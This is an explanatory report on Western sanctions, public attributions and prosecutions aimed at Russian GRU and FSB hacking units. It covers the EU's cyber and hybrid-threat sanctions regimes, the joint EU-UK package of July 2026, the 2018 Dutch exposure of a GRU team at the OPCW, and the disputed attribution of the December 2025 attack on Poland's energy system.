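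| 19 December 2018 | US | More than a dozen officers, including Netyksho, Morenets and Serebriakov | The 2016 election, hacking of anti-doping bodies and the OPCW, the Skripal poisoning |
| 30 July 2020 | EU | Alexey Minin, Aleksei Morenets, Evgenii Serebriakov, Oleg Sotnikov; Unit 74455 | The attempt on the OPCW; NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid |
| 22 October 2020 | EU | Igor Kostyukov, Dmitry Badin; Unit 26165 | The 2015 hack of the German parliament |
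| 16 December 2024 | EU, hybrid regime | Unit 29155 and people linked to it | Assassinations, bombings and cyberattacks |
| 27 January 2025 | EU | Nikolay Korchagin, Vitaly Shevchenko, Yuriy Denisov of Unit 29155 | Theft of data from Estonian ministries in 2020 |
| 18 July 2025 | UK | Unit 29155 and 18 officers of all three units | Reconnaissance for the Mariupol strikes, malware aimed at Yulia Skripal, cyberattacks on Ukraine |
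| December 2025 | UK | The GRU as a whole | The Salisbury poisoning |
| 15 December 2025 | EU, hybrid regime | Members of Unit 29155 and its hacking group, Cadet Blizzard | Attacks on government bodies in Ukraine and on EU and NATO states |

The United States listed the GRU under CAATSA in March 2018, the first penalty that any government linked to NotPetya. OFAC had blocked the GRU's property 15 months earlier, so the new listing changed little for the agency itself and mainly added a threat to foreign banks.

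The July 2020 listings were the first under the EU's cyber sanctions regime, and ministers named Chinese and North Korean targets on the same day. For NotPetya, the EU listed Unit 74455 but none of the people involved. American prosecutors charged six of them less than three months later.

EUbusiness reports that, in the Estonian case, the three officers' unit stole sensitive information, including business secrets and health records. Governments have usually tolerated such espionage more readily than sabotage, but the EU's test depends on the effect of an attack and makes no exception for spying.

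Britain added only one GRU unit, Unit 29155, to its sanctions list in July 2025. The government's announcement, *UK sanctions Russian spies at the heart of Putin's malicious regime*, counts three units among the day's targets, but a note near the end shows that Units 74455 and 26165 were already listed. Ministers only published new evidence about those two. According to this evidence, Unit 26165 carried out online reconnaissance for missile strikes on Mariupol, including the strike on a theatre where hundreds of civilians died, and GRU officers put malware on Yulia Skripal's device five years before the attempt to kill her and her father.

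At least 13 of the 18 officers on the British list already faced American charges, some for seven years. But it includes only two of the men charged in the NotPetya indictment, Kovalev and Ochichenko, and omits the four accused of preparing that attack. Prosecutors attribute no specific part in it to Kovalev or Ochichenko.

US sanctions against the GRU have also covered front organisations. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* announced sanctions on a GRU-affiliated organisation in Moscow and the organisation's director over interference in the 2024 US election.

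### The EU's regime for hybrid threats

The EU's 2019 sanctions regime covers only cyberattacks, so the EU could not use it against people who burned down warehouses or jammed aircraft navigation. On 8 October 2024 it adopted a second regime, Decision 2024/2643, aimed at Russia's "destabilising activities". Officials call these hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage, disinformation and interference in elections.

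Under the EU's cyber regime, the Council has to show that an attack had a significant effect, but it can list a hacker without holding any government responsible for him. The hybrid regime has no such threshold of damage. It applies to people who carry out or support actions that are attributable to the Russian government and undermine democracy, stability or security in the EU or elsewhere. A colonel who organises several kinds of operation fits more easily under the hybrid regime.

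In December 2024 the EU imposed its first sanctions over Russian hybrid threats on 16 people and three organisations, including people involved in Unit 29155 and staff of other intelligence agencies, according to The Record's *EU issues first-ever sanctions over 'Russian hybrid threats'*. Kyiv Post's *Europe Targets Kremlin Disinformation, Cyber Networks in New Sanctions Push* reports that the EU later extended the sanctions regime to people who finance such operations and gave itself the power to suspend Russian media outlets' broadcasting licences.

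The list then grew quickly. In July 2025 ministers added a GRU officer and several propagandists, which Kyiv Independent says brought the total to 47 people and 15 organisations. By December the total was 59 people and 17 organisations. The additions that month included an electronic warfare battalion in Kaliningrad that had disrupted GPS signals in several member states, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *EU expands sanctions against Russia due to hybrid and cyber threats* (2025). The entry ministers approved in July 2026 was number 80 on the list of people, while the cyber list, which is five years older, had reached only number 27.

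Ukrinform's *EU imposes sanctions on Russian propagandists, those responsible for cyberattacks* explains that the Council reviews the regime every year. In 2025, the Council set it to run until 9 October 2026.

### The package of 13 July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the EU and Britain announced cyber sanctions together for the first time. The EU listed nine people and four organisations, and Britain listed 23 people and one company. David O'Sullivan, the EU's sanctions envoy, told the Kyiv Independent that the two had never before aligned their measures ahead of an announcement. Each still acted under its own law, and only eight of the 29 different names appear on both lists.

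| | On both lists | EU only | UK only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU officers and their company | Ivan Kasyanenko, Evgeniy Bashev, Roman Puntus, Impuls | | Vyacheslav Stafeyev, Ivan Senin |
| Hacktivists | Yuliya Pankratova, Denis Degtyarenko | Z-Pentest | |
| Criminal services | Maksim Voronin, Maksim Gordienko | Vitaly Kovalev, Alexander Volosovik, Media Land, ML.Cloud | |
| The media company Rybar | | | Ten directors, managers and designers |
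| Others | | | Aleksandr Shepelev, Dmitriy Voronov, Sultan Omarov, Marat Zhurkin |

The most senior targets were Stafeyev, Senin and Kasyanenko, whom the UK government accuses of directing the GRU's cyber and hybrid operations. The UK listed all three under its cyber regulations, while the EU listed only Kasyanenko, under its hybrid regime.

The EU's published reasons for listing Kasyanenko suggest why it did not use its 2019 cyber sanctions regime. The Council describes him as a lieutenant general and deputy commander of the GRU's Special Operations Service, which absorbed parts of Unit 29155. It says he coordinated operations linked to the Skripal poisoning and connects him to the management of Wagner mercenary networks in Africa. It also mentions alleged payments for attacks on American and allied personnel in Afghanistan. It cites no cyberattacks, so a listing under the 2019 regime would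 have been hard to defend in court.

The EU put Bashev and Puntus, both of Unit 29155, on its cyber sanctions list. According to the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026), Puntus had a leading role in organising the unit's attacks and recruiting its hackers. Bashev allegedly controlled a server used for hacking and supported the unit through his firm, Impuls. In both listings, the Council cites attacks on essential services in member states, "notably in the transport sector", and the WhisperGate campaign against Ukraine.

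Most of the other targets formally work outside the state. Pankratova and Degtyarenko belong to Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, a self-described activist group that the Council links to Unit 74455. Pankratova also founded Z-Pentest, which attacked a Danish water utility in December 2024. Media Land rents out servers and shields its criminal customers from the police. Voronin and Gordienko are accused of developing and selling Lumma Stealer, a program that collects passwords from infected computers. It had at least 2,100 victims in Britain in the preceding six months, and the British say that Russian spies have used the stolen passwords.

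Britain also sanctioned ten people from Rybar, which it accuses of spreading false stories about Ukraine and interfering in elections in Moldova and Armenia. ComplexDiscovery notes that ministers listed them under the general Russia sanctions, leaving 14 names under the cyber regulations.

On the same day, the EU and Britain blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for the failed attack on Poland's power grid. The EU's sanctions, however, targeted officers of another Russian service, and none of the 13 entries in the legal texts mentions Centre 16 or the Polish attack. Associated Press' *EU and Britain target Russian intelligence officers over a major cyberspying campaign* (2026) incorrectly says that the EU focused its sanctions on Centre 16.

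The United States did not join the package, but that day it signed a technical advisory with agencies from a dozen allied countries. The advisory warned that Centre 16 was looking for internet devices with default or weak passwords, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the United States also sanctioned a VPN service at about the same time, in a separate action.

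In some cases, the United States had acted before the EU. It sanctioned Pankratova and Degtyarenko in July 2024. It froze the assets of Volosovik, Media Land's owner, on 19 November 2025 (PolicyRisk, *Treasury Slaps Sanctions on Russian Cyber Criminal's U.S. Assets*, 2025), nearly eight months before the EU did.

Russia's Foreign Ministry first told a state news agency that it would give an unspecified "appropriate response", according to The Express Tribune's *UK targets Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026). The next day, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov rejected the accusations and called the sanctions illegal. Russia has long argued that only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, may impose sanctions. In AFP's *Russia slams 'baseless' EU accusations of cyber attacks* (2026), Peskov also says the measures will not affect Russian policy because the country has adapted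 to tens of thousands of sanctions and learned to get around them.

### Slow decisions, short reasons and little money to freeze

The EU listed Unit 26165 more than five years after the German parliament hack. It imposed sanctions three years after NotPetya and more than four years after the thefts in Estonia. It listed Bashev and Puntus four and a half years after WhisperGate, and almost two years after American prosecutors had charged five other officers of their unit over that attack.

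The EU's need for unanimity accounts for less of the delay than one might expect. The EU had no cyber sanctions law until almost two years after the NotPetya attack. It listed Unit 29155 in December 2024 and Korchagin, Shevchenko and Denisov the following month, while Britain, where one minister decides, did not list any of the four until July 2025. Gathering evidence that a government is prepared to use probably takes longer than getting 27 ministers to agree on a listing.

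The need for unanimity is a bigger obstacle when sanctions would hurt the members' own economies. On the morning of 13 July, EU governments were still arguing over a much larger package against the Russian economy, their 21st since the 2022 invasion. The Express Tribune reports that the unresolved issues included a ban on maritime services and tighter limits on Russian gas. Lithuania's foreign minister complained that colleagues were putting economic interests above security. Member states lose no trade when the EU bars a GRU colonel from visiting, which makes such listings easy to agree on but is also a reason to doubt how much they hurt Russia.

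Officials defend the procedure by stressing the weight of a collective response. The EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) presents coordinated attribution and sanctions as a way for the EU and its members to act together. A single EU decision binds 27 countries at once, which matters for a travel ban because the region has few internal border checks.

Peskov also complained that the accusations come without evidence. He would presumably reject any evidence, but the published reasons are indeed short, and they give a reader far less to check than an American indictment does. The entries for Bashev and Puntus do not say which transport systems their unit attacked, in which countries or when. The entry for Voronin gives no date of birth and describes his nationality as "allegedly Russian", which could make it hard for a bank to recognise him. Kasyanenko's entry relies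 on phrases such as "has been linked to".

The published reasons are a summary, and the Council would have to produce its evidence if a listed officer went to court. But an officer who sued would be asking foreign judges to examine work that his government denies. Governments have also published some evidence separately. On the day of the July package, France released a technical report that identified 11 of Centre 16's interception sites and two companies said to support its hacking. The report supports the accusation against the FSB, but not the entries for the GRU officers.

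The sanctions are weak in practice because GRU officers are unlikely to keep much money in the West. Neither the British announcements of 2025 and 2026 nor the EU's account of the July package gives a figure for frozen GRU assets. Impuls, one of the few listed companies directly tied to the GRU, is registered at a flat in Rostov-on-Don.

Officials reply that the listings have a wider purpose. The EEAS says they raise the cost of Russia's cyber activities, disrupt the network behind them and hold those responsible to account. Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, said they "strike at the core" of the criminal networks that support the Russian state. The argument is more convincing for the listed businesses than for the officers, because a business may depend on the EU in ways that a general in Moscow does not. A company that rents out servers needs customers, suppliers and a way to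 take payments, and many of these may be outside Russia. ML.Cloud, which provides Media Land's technical infrastructure, is registered in Riga, so Latvian banks and data centres have to stop serving it.

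## Public attribution by the United Kingdom and the Netherlands

A government can publicly accuse the GRU once ministers are sure enough of the facts and think publishing them is worthwhile. It does not need a grand jury, a sanctions law or the consent of the 26 other EU member states. British ministers have made such accusations regularly since 2018, mostly publishing conclusions rather than evidence. The Dutch are best known for a single case, in which they published photographs of what they had found in a car boot.

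### How officials reach a conclusion

Investigators begin with what the attackers left behind, such as malicious programs, login records and the addresses of servers. They compare this material with earlier attacks, and researchers give each recurring pattern a name, such as Sandworm or APT28. The name stands for a set of tools and habits, so someone still has to show which organisation uses them. An attribution to the GRU therefore usually depends on two claims, either of which can be wrong: that the attack fits the pattern, and that the pattern belongs to the GRU.

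A single trace can mislead investigators, because hackers work through other people's computers. The Slovak security company ESET traced one server used in a 2025 attack on Poland to a children's programming school in Vladivostok, which the hackers had probably also broken into. Attackers also plant false clues, as Unit 74455 allegedly did at the 2018 Olympics by imitating North Korean code. Intelligence agencies can check such traces against informants' reports, intercepted messages or data from the attackers' own machines, sources that private companies rarely have.

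In Britain, the technical assessment comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Its analysts use fixed phrases for probability. Emerging Europe's *No surprises* (2020) explains that "almost certainly" means more than 95%. A weaker phrase, "highly likely", means roughly 80 to 90%. The UK government's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* uses this weaker phrase in blaming North Korean hackers for WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that struck 300,000 computers.

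Analysts also state their confidence, which is a judgement about the quality of the evidence. They can have high confidence in an assessment that something is only likely.

Ministers then decide whom to hold responsible. The UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, published in October 2018, states in its notes that the GRU was almost certainly behind a list of attacks. It adds that, given this assessment and "the broader context", the government had judged that the Kremlin was responsible. The judgement about the Kremlin is a political inference. It is reasonable to assume that a military service does not run a campaign like this for years against its leaders' wishes, but Britain published no evidence of an order.

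Allies often join in public attributions. The Australian Government (2018) blamed Russia for NotPetya a day after Britain did, relying on advice from its own intelligence agencies and consultation with the British and American governments. A long list of supporting countries shows diplomatic agreement but is weaker evidence about the facts, since several of those countries may be relying on the same British or American intelligence.

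Publishing evidence can also show the GRU how it was caught. Officials have to weigh that risk against the credibility that evidence adds, and they often publish only their conclusions.

### The Hague, April 2018

The Dutch faced an easier choice, because the GRU already knew how the Dutch had caught its men.

Aleksei Morenets, Evgenii Serebriakov, Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin landed at Schiphol airport on 10 April 2018 with diplomatic passports. They hired a car and parked it at the Marriott hotel beside the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog. The boot held equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks, and a jacket on the rear shelf hid the antenna. Dutch military intelligence (the MIVD) intervened on 13 April, with support from the country's civilian intelligence service and the British. The equipment was switched on at the time, according to the defence ministry's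 statement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). The Star's *Four men believed to have spied on MH 17 caught* (2018) reports that the men had not managed to get into the network.

The Dutch escorted them out of the country instead of arresting them, and said nothing publicly for almost six months. During that time, on 6 August, the US Justice Department asked the Dutch public prosecutor for legal assistance. The prosecutor supplied information based on an "official report" from the MIVD. Dutch intelligence services write these reports to set out selected findings that prosecutors can use. The Americans could therefore use the MIVD's findings without seeing all of its files.

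On 4 October the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, and the head of the MIVD, Onno Eichelsheim, presented the case at a press conference. A photograph in Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018) shows the British ambassador sitting beside them. They displayed pictures of the equipment and the four passports, two of which had consecutive numbers. They also showed a taxi receipt that one of the men had apparently kept for his expenses. It was for a ride on 10 April from a street beside a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport.

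The men's equipment also linked the team to earlier operations. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that data on a laptop suggested someone had used it in Lausanne to hack the World Anti-Doping Agency. Investigators found that one of the four had also been active in Malaysia, where he targeted the inquiry into the shooting down of Flight MH17 over Ukraine.

The announcement was coordinated. American prosecutors unsealed their charges the same day, and at 1 p.m. the British added four operations, including the one in The Hague, to a list they had already published. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also issued statements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2018). The OPCW (2018) reported that Dutch officials also briefed its director-general that day.

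Governments seldom publish this much about a counter-intelligence operation. The Dutch cabinet said that exposing the men would "hamper any further attempts by them to operate internationally". This reasoning fits a close-access team better than most hackers. An officer who breaks into networks from a desk in Moscow can carry on after newspapers publish his photograph, but one who has to pass through airports and check into hotels becomes much less useful. Bijleveld gave another reason later that month. NL Times' *Netherlands in "cyber war" with Russia, Defense Minister says* (2018) reports that she wanted the Dutch public to "get rid of naivety" about such attacks.

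The evidence also let outsiders make their own discoveries. The investigative group Bellingcat used the real name and date of birth the Dutch had released to look up Morenets in a leaked database of Russian car registrations. His car was registered at the address of Unit 26165. Bellingcat then searched for other cars registered there and found 305 people, many of them presumably GRU officers. The Dutch had not published the unit's address or the name of anyone else on that list.

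The GRU continued to target the OPCW after the Dutch expelled its team. According to the British list, GRU hackers were emailing the organisation's staff while impersonating the Swiss authorities by May 2018, weeks after the expulsion. The Dutch had stopped one operation and exposed four officers, but the officers' colleagues in Russia could still target the organisation by email.

In September 2024 the MIVD joined allied agencies in warning that Unit 29155 was trying to gather information on arms deliveries to Ukraine and disrupt them. The MIVD told DutchNews.nl (2024) that the unit had not yet targeted the Netherlands, but that the country was at risk because much of the aid passes through it. In April 2025 the MIVD disclosed that Russian hackers had attacked the digital control system of an unnamed Dutch public facility the year before. *Dutch intelligence reports Russian cyber attack*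 (Ali, 2025) notes that this was the first known Russian attack on the country's critical infrastructure.

### The British series

Over seven years, Britain went from publicly accusing the Russian military to naming individual GRU officers.

*Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, a UK government statement from February 2018, appears to be the first in which Britain formally blamed the Russian state for a particular cyberattack. The minister, Lord Ahmad, named the Russian military but not the GRU. By October, officials were describing his statement as an attribution to the GRU, so they had become either surer or more willing to say what they already believed.

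The October 2018 list was broader than earlier attributions. Security companies had given Russian hacking groups a confusing variety of names, and the British listed twelve of them as belonging to the GRU, including APT28, Fancy Bear, Sandworm and Voodoo Bear. Digital Watch's *UK and partners attribute series of cyber-attacks to Russia* notes that observers had previously linked another name on the list, CyberCaliphate, to the Islamic State. Officials did not sort the names by unit, so readers could not tell from the list that the people who stole the Democratic Party's documents mostly belonged to a different unit from those who wrote NotPetya.

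The list also covered four incidents that Britain had not previously attributed to the GRU, among them BadRabbit, a program that encrypted hard drives in October 2017. BadRabbit disrupted the Kyiv metro and Odesa airport, but also Russia's central bank and two Russian media outlets. This allowed Jeremy Hunt, the foreign secretary, to argue that the GRU was willing to harm Russians. Officials called the attacks a "flagrant violation of international law" but did not specify which rules the attacks broke.

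On 28 October 2019, hackers defaced websites in Georgia and knocked two national television stations off the air for several hours. Britain blamed the GRU less than four months later, whereas it had taken nearly eight months to attribute NotPetya. TechRadar's *UK points finger at Russia over massive Georgia cyberattack* (2020) put the number of websites at more than 2,000, though American prosecutors later counted about 15,000.

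The NCSC attributed the 2019 cyber-attack on Georgia to the GRU centre that runs Sandworm. In the UK government's *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks* (2020), ministers publicly supported Georgia, which belongs to neither NATO nor the EU. About 20 countries condemned Russia, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s 2019 cyber attack against Georgia followed by full-spectrum propaganda effort* (2020). Eight months later, on the day the United States announced the NotPetya charges, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* listed earlier attacks in a table and attributed them all to a single unit.

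In July 2025 Britain named and sanctioned 18 GRU officers. Besides the names, the announcement was new in linking hacking to killing, through its accusations about the Mariupol missile strikes and the malware on Yulia Skripal's device. Officials called this new evidence, but they mostly described what the GRU had done and said little about how they knew. NATO and the EU condemned Russia the same day, and the EU named the GRU in the EEAS's *Hybrid threats / Russia* as part of a "deliberate and systematic pattern" of hostile behaviour.

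### Who attacked Poland's energy system?

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant supplying heat to nearly half a million customers. They damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms and cut communications with grid operators, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heat plant, they tried to run a previously unknown data-erasing program, which ESET named DynoWiper, but security software blocked it.

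Polish politicians quickly blamed Russia, but it was harder to determine which Russian service was responsible. After a meeting in mid-January, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that some evidence pointed to Russian intelligence services but that there was no definitive proof, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*.

ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm, and so to the GRU, with medium confidence. DynoWiper resembled a program that Sandworm had used against a Ukrainian financial institution a month earlier. Both skipped certain folders and treated small files differently from large ones. The attackers had also spread DynoWiper through Group Policy, the Windows feature that lets an administrator change every computer on a network at once, as Sandworm often does. Sandworm had long attacked energy companies, and ESET knew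 of no other recently active group that had used data-erasing programs against targets in the EU.

ESET's researchers also noted that the attack did not fit Sandworm's usual behaviour in Poland, where it had usually spied quietly or disguised its attacks as ransomware. They limited their conclusion to the data-wiping program because they had not seen how the attackers got in, and suggested that another group might have done the early work. *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, by Dragos, an American company that was helping with the response, blamed the attack with "moderate confidence" on a group Dragos calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm.

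CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, came to a different conclusion on 30 January. Its analysts looked mainly at the attackers' infrastructure. The attackers had worked through hijacked servers and Cisco routers, and the team found more hijacked devices with almost identical characteristics. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* says these largely match the network of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Berserk Bear. The FBI had linked that group to the FSB's Centre 16 in August 2025.

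The Polish analysts also examined the code behind ESET's attribution to Sandworm. They agreed that DynoWiper looked somewhat like Sandworm's programs but thought the resemblance was too slight to support an attribution. The script that spread it used a familiar Sandworm technique but shared no code with known Sandworm scripts. A second erasing program, used against the manufacturer, had no distinctive features to compare, and an AI language model had probably written most of it. As more attackers generate their code this way, comparing programming styles will presumably become less useful.

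CERT Polska said it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part. The findings would be compatible if the FSB broke in and the GRU supplied the erasing program. ESET had seen a similar arrangement in Ukraine in 2025, when another group gained access to targets and passed it to Sandworm. But CERT Polska found that the attackers had also used the FSB-linked infrastructure to deliver the program, which makes a clean handover between the two services less likely.

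ESET and CERT Polska both had to rely on the hacking groups' past behaviour, which can change. ESET's argument from elimination works only if no new group has started erasing data in the EU. CERT Polska's conclusion requires that one has, since nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by Static Tundra before. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that the FSB hackers had always had the means and the question had been whether they had the motivation.

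On 13 July 2026, Britain formally attributed the attack on the grid to the FSB's Centre 16, and the EU, in the EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, accused the unit of sabotage against Polish infrastructure, "including combined heat and power plants". Neither government text explains why officials blamed the FSB rather than the GRU. But according to ComplexDiscovery, the allied advisory on Centre 16 published that day describes weaknesses in Cisco equipment, which is consistent with the hijacked routers in CERT Polska's report.

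Attribution to the FSB is now better supported, because governments with access to secret intelligence reached the same conclusion as the team that studied the infrastructure. The GRU could still have contributed code or advice. ESET linked only the erasing program to Sandworm, with medium confidence, so its claim could still be correct if the FSB carried out the attack. The headline "Sandworm attacked Poland" leaves out those limits.

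Sources have also continued to name Sandworm. At the end of July, the American research organisation MITRE, which keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking campaigns, still recorded both attributions in *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026). In August, SecurityWeek's *Novel Private APN Pivot Let Hackers Sabotage Second Polish Energy Facility* blamed Sandworm without mentioning the FSB in its account of the December attacks.

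That article concerned another heat plant, serving about 50,000 people, which the hackers had struck the same morning. They shut down a steam turbine, and the plant's operators assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. Investigators needed more than three months to establish what had happened, partly because so much evidence was gone. The hackers had wrecked the device they used to enter the plant and reset a firewall and a router. The operators then erased more records by restoring the damaged controllers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the team could reconstruct the hackers' route only because the router's old software had kept a list of logins through the reset. CERT Polska did not attribute this attack to anyone.

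### What follows if officials name the wrong service

The difference between the GRU and the FSB hardly matters for a complaint against Russia as a state, because both are organs of that state and international law treats their acts as Russia's own. If Britain had blamed the GRU for the Polish attack and later corrected itself, it would still have been right to summon the Russian ambassador.

Mistakes matter more in measures against individuals. If prosecutors had followed the first reports and charged officers of Unit 74455, they would probably have accused people who had nothing to do with breaking into the Polish networks. A trial would normally expose such a mistake, but none of the GRU cases has reached trial. The main protection comes before that stage, because a resemblance between two programs is not evidence that a particular person committed a particular act.

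In the EU, a wrongly listed officer could ask the General Court to annul the listing. He would have a good case if the Polish attack were the only reason given. Unit 74455 would have a much weaker case, because the Council also cites NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's grid. Naming the wrong service matters less under the EU's hybrid regime, which requires a link to the Russian government rather than to a particular service. Ministers avoided the problem in July 2026 by leaving the Polish attack out of their new listings.

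When a government attributes an attack to the wrong service, the officers who carried it out learn that investigators are looking in the wrong place. Officers of the service that was blamed learn that they can be punished for something they did not do.

### Other European governments

Several EU countries began making public attributions later than Britain. In May 2024, Germany accused APT28 of hacking Social Democratic Party email accounts, and Czechia accused it of attacking Czech institutions. European Interest's *EU condemns Russia’s persistent hybrid campaigns against the EU* reports that the EU recalled attacks on democratic institutions in the two countries when it condemned Russia in July 2025.

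France first publicly blamed the GRU for cyberattacks in April 2025, having long preferred to raise such matters privately. It accused APT28 of targeting about a dozen French organisations since 2021, and of earlier operations against TV5 Monde and the 2017 presidential election. In 2017, the head of the French cybersecurity agency had said the hack of Emmanuel Macron's campaign was so simple that almost anyone could have done it.

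By July 2026 France was publishing more in its attributions than most countries. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) names Unit 61240 as the FSB unit responsible for French targets and describes individual thefts. The accompanying technical report came from a joint centre of the cybersecurity agency, the domestic and foreign intelligence services, the arms procurement agency and the military's cyber command.

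### Russian denials and the shortage of evidence

Russia denies the accusations and usually complains that its accusers have shown no proof. Its embassy in London called the NotPetya accusation "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). The foreign ministry denied any part in the attacks on Georgia. In June 2026 President Putin called Europe's allegations of sabotage and cyberattacks baseless and said they were meant to justify "aggressive plans" against Russia, The Record reports.

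After the Dutch had shown the passports and the contents of the car, Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov could not plausibly deny that the men had been in The Hague, so he called their visit a routine trip. Russia did not confess, but the evidence forced Lavrov to offer an explanation that others could judge.

Most attributions give outsiders much less information. London South East's *US, Britain accuse Russia of aggressive cyberattacks on Georgia* notes that the NCSC did not publish its assessment of the attacks. The public therefore had only the government's claim and a percentage for how confident it was. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, argued in May 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish the information behind an attribution. A group of government experts at the United Nations, including a Russian, had agreed in 2015 that such accusations "should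 be substantiated", but did not say how or to whom.

Secrecy is easy to defend when evidence comes from an informant or from a computer that Western spies can still read. It also matters little to close allies, who can see some of the intelligence, or to the Russian government, which knows what its officers did. But it leaves neutral governments, judges and ordinary citizens unpersuaded, because they have no access to the files. They can look at Britain's record, and nobody has publicly shown that any of its accusations against the GRU was false. American prosecutors also backed up the accusation about Georgia with a more detailed account eight months later, although they work for an allied government.

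The handling of the Polish attack shows that governments could have been more open about their evidence. CERT Polska published the addresses of the attackers' servers, uploaded the malicious files so that anyone could repeat the analysis, and said which questions it could not answer. Britain and the EU attributed the attack more firmly six months later but did not explain why they had rejected the GRU theory, which specialists were still repeating in August. A paragraph of explanation about the routers and the code would have revealed little that CERT Polska had not already published.

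## The case that the measures impose useful costs

John Carlin headed the US Justice Department's National Security Division when it first charged foreign officials with hacking. In that case, announced in May 2014, prosecutors accused five Chinese army officers of stealing trade secrets from American companies. China was unlikely to hand them over. In a speech at Harvard Law School in December 2015, Carlin raised the sceptics' question of why the government should investigate people it might never catch.

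He answered that public attribution can deter hackers even without an arrest. It also helps victims by acknowledging what happened to them and prompting others to improve their defences. Perhaps most importantly, he said, the rest of the government cannot act until investigators work out who was responsible. The FBI attributed the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea within weeks, and the United States imposed sanctions less than two months after the attack.

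Carlin modeled his approach to hackers on counterterrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States combined military force, prosecutions, financial sanctions and diplomacy, and he wanted officials to choose among their tools against hackers in the same way. In a law journal article whose introduction appears in Wittes's *John Carlin on "Detect, Disrupt, Deter"* (2016), he describes the charges against the Chinese officers as "pieces of a larger deterrence strategy". He adds that the government might have to change or abandon some of its methods if they proved ineffective.

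### The Chinese precedent

Carlin's best example was China. In September 2015, sixteen months after the charges, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The G20 countries made a similar pledge that November, and security companies reported a significant drop in Chinese thefts from American firms. CSIS's *Detect, Disrupt, Deter* (2016), a notice for a talk by Carlin, called the charges perhaps the most effective step the United States had ever taken to deter hackers.

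But China also faced pressure from other measures. Obama's sanctions order of April 2015 threatened companies that profited from stolen secrets. "That changed China," Carlin later said, according to Federal News Network. Canadian police had also arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who was helping military hackers steal the designs of American aircraft. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) cites reporting that Chinese officials took this arrest more seriously than the charges against the five officers.

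The improvement did not last either, and by late 2017 and early 2018 researchers were reporting that Chinese theft of trade secrets had increased again. The episode is better evidence for Carlin's argument for combining measures than for relying on indictments alone. It may also be a poor guide to the GRU, because China could promise to stop stealing for its companies without giving up military or political espionage. Russia would give up much more by agreeing to stop sabotaging Ukraine during a war.

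In April 2026, Paul, Weiss reported that Carlin, now in private practice at the firm, still wanted to raise attackers' costs so that fewer people would be hit (*John Carlin Discusses Cyberattack Prevention With Harvard Law Bulletin*, 2026).

### Deterrence and disruption

In *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, Maurer and Hinck (2019) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, offer a more modest defence. They examined the public US cases since 2013 involving state-linked hacking or online influence campaigns, and found 24, with 195 counts against 93 foreigners.

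Maurer and Hinck concluded that the charges had not hurt hostile states enough to make them stop. Many critics say the same, but Maurer and Hinck think it is the wrong reason to reject the policy. They see more promise in disrupting a state's operations than in deterring it over the long term. By disruption they mean scaring a freelance hacker away from a spy agency as well as seizing its servers. Other defenders of the measures use the word "friction", which is a clearer name for scaring hackers away.

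Maurer and Hinck list six purposes that charges can serve:

| Purpose | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribute an attack | Charges in 2016 told American banks that Iran was behind the attacks on their websites |
| Disrupt networks of hackers | Canada arrested Karim Baratov, who had helped Russian FSB officers hack Yahoo |
| Support other government action | The US Treasury sanctioned GRU officers named in the 2018 indictments |
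| Give victims redress and defenders credit | Charges can confirm what private security companies had already concluded |
| Press states to stop | The 2014 charges added to the pressure that led to the agreement with China |
| Build norms | The G7 endorsed a proposed norm against election interference by hacking in 2018 |

They write that results most often fall short of expectations when officials hope to change a state's behaviour. They partly blame the Justice Department, which, at press conferences, kept presenting charges as a way to deter hackers.

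Charges may also suit some kinds of attack better than others. Apart from election interference, only two of the 24 cases concerned critical infrastructure. Maurer and Hinck suggest that a detailed indictment for such an attack could show others how to repeat it, especially if nobody is arrested. They wrote this 17 months before the NotPetya indictment, which described attacks on Ukraine's power grid in some detail.

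Defenders also ask what would happen if governments did nothing. On the day of the October 2018 charges against the GRU, Adam Hickey, a senior lawyer in the National Security Division, asked a cybersecurity conference to imagine a world without such charges, in which companies would have to accuse foreign hackers on their own (Hickey 2018). He also conceded that "we will not prosecute our way to cybersecurity".

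Once a government regularly brings charges, an attack that leads to none can look to the attackers as if the government has accepted it. They do not know that prosecutors may simply lack evidence they can use in court.

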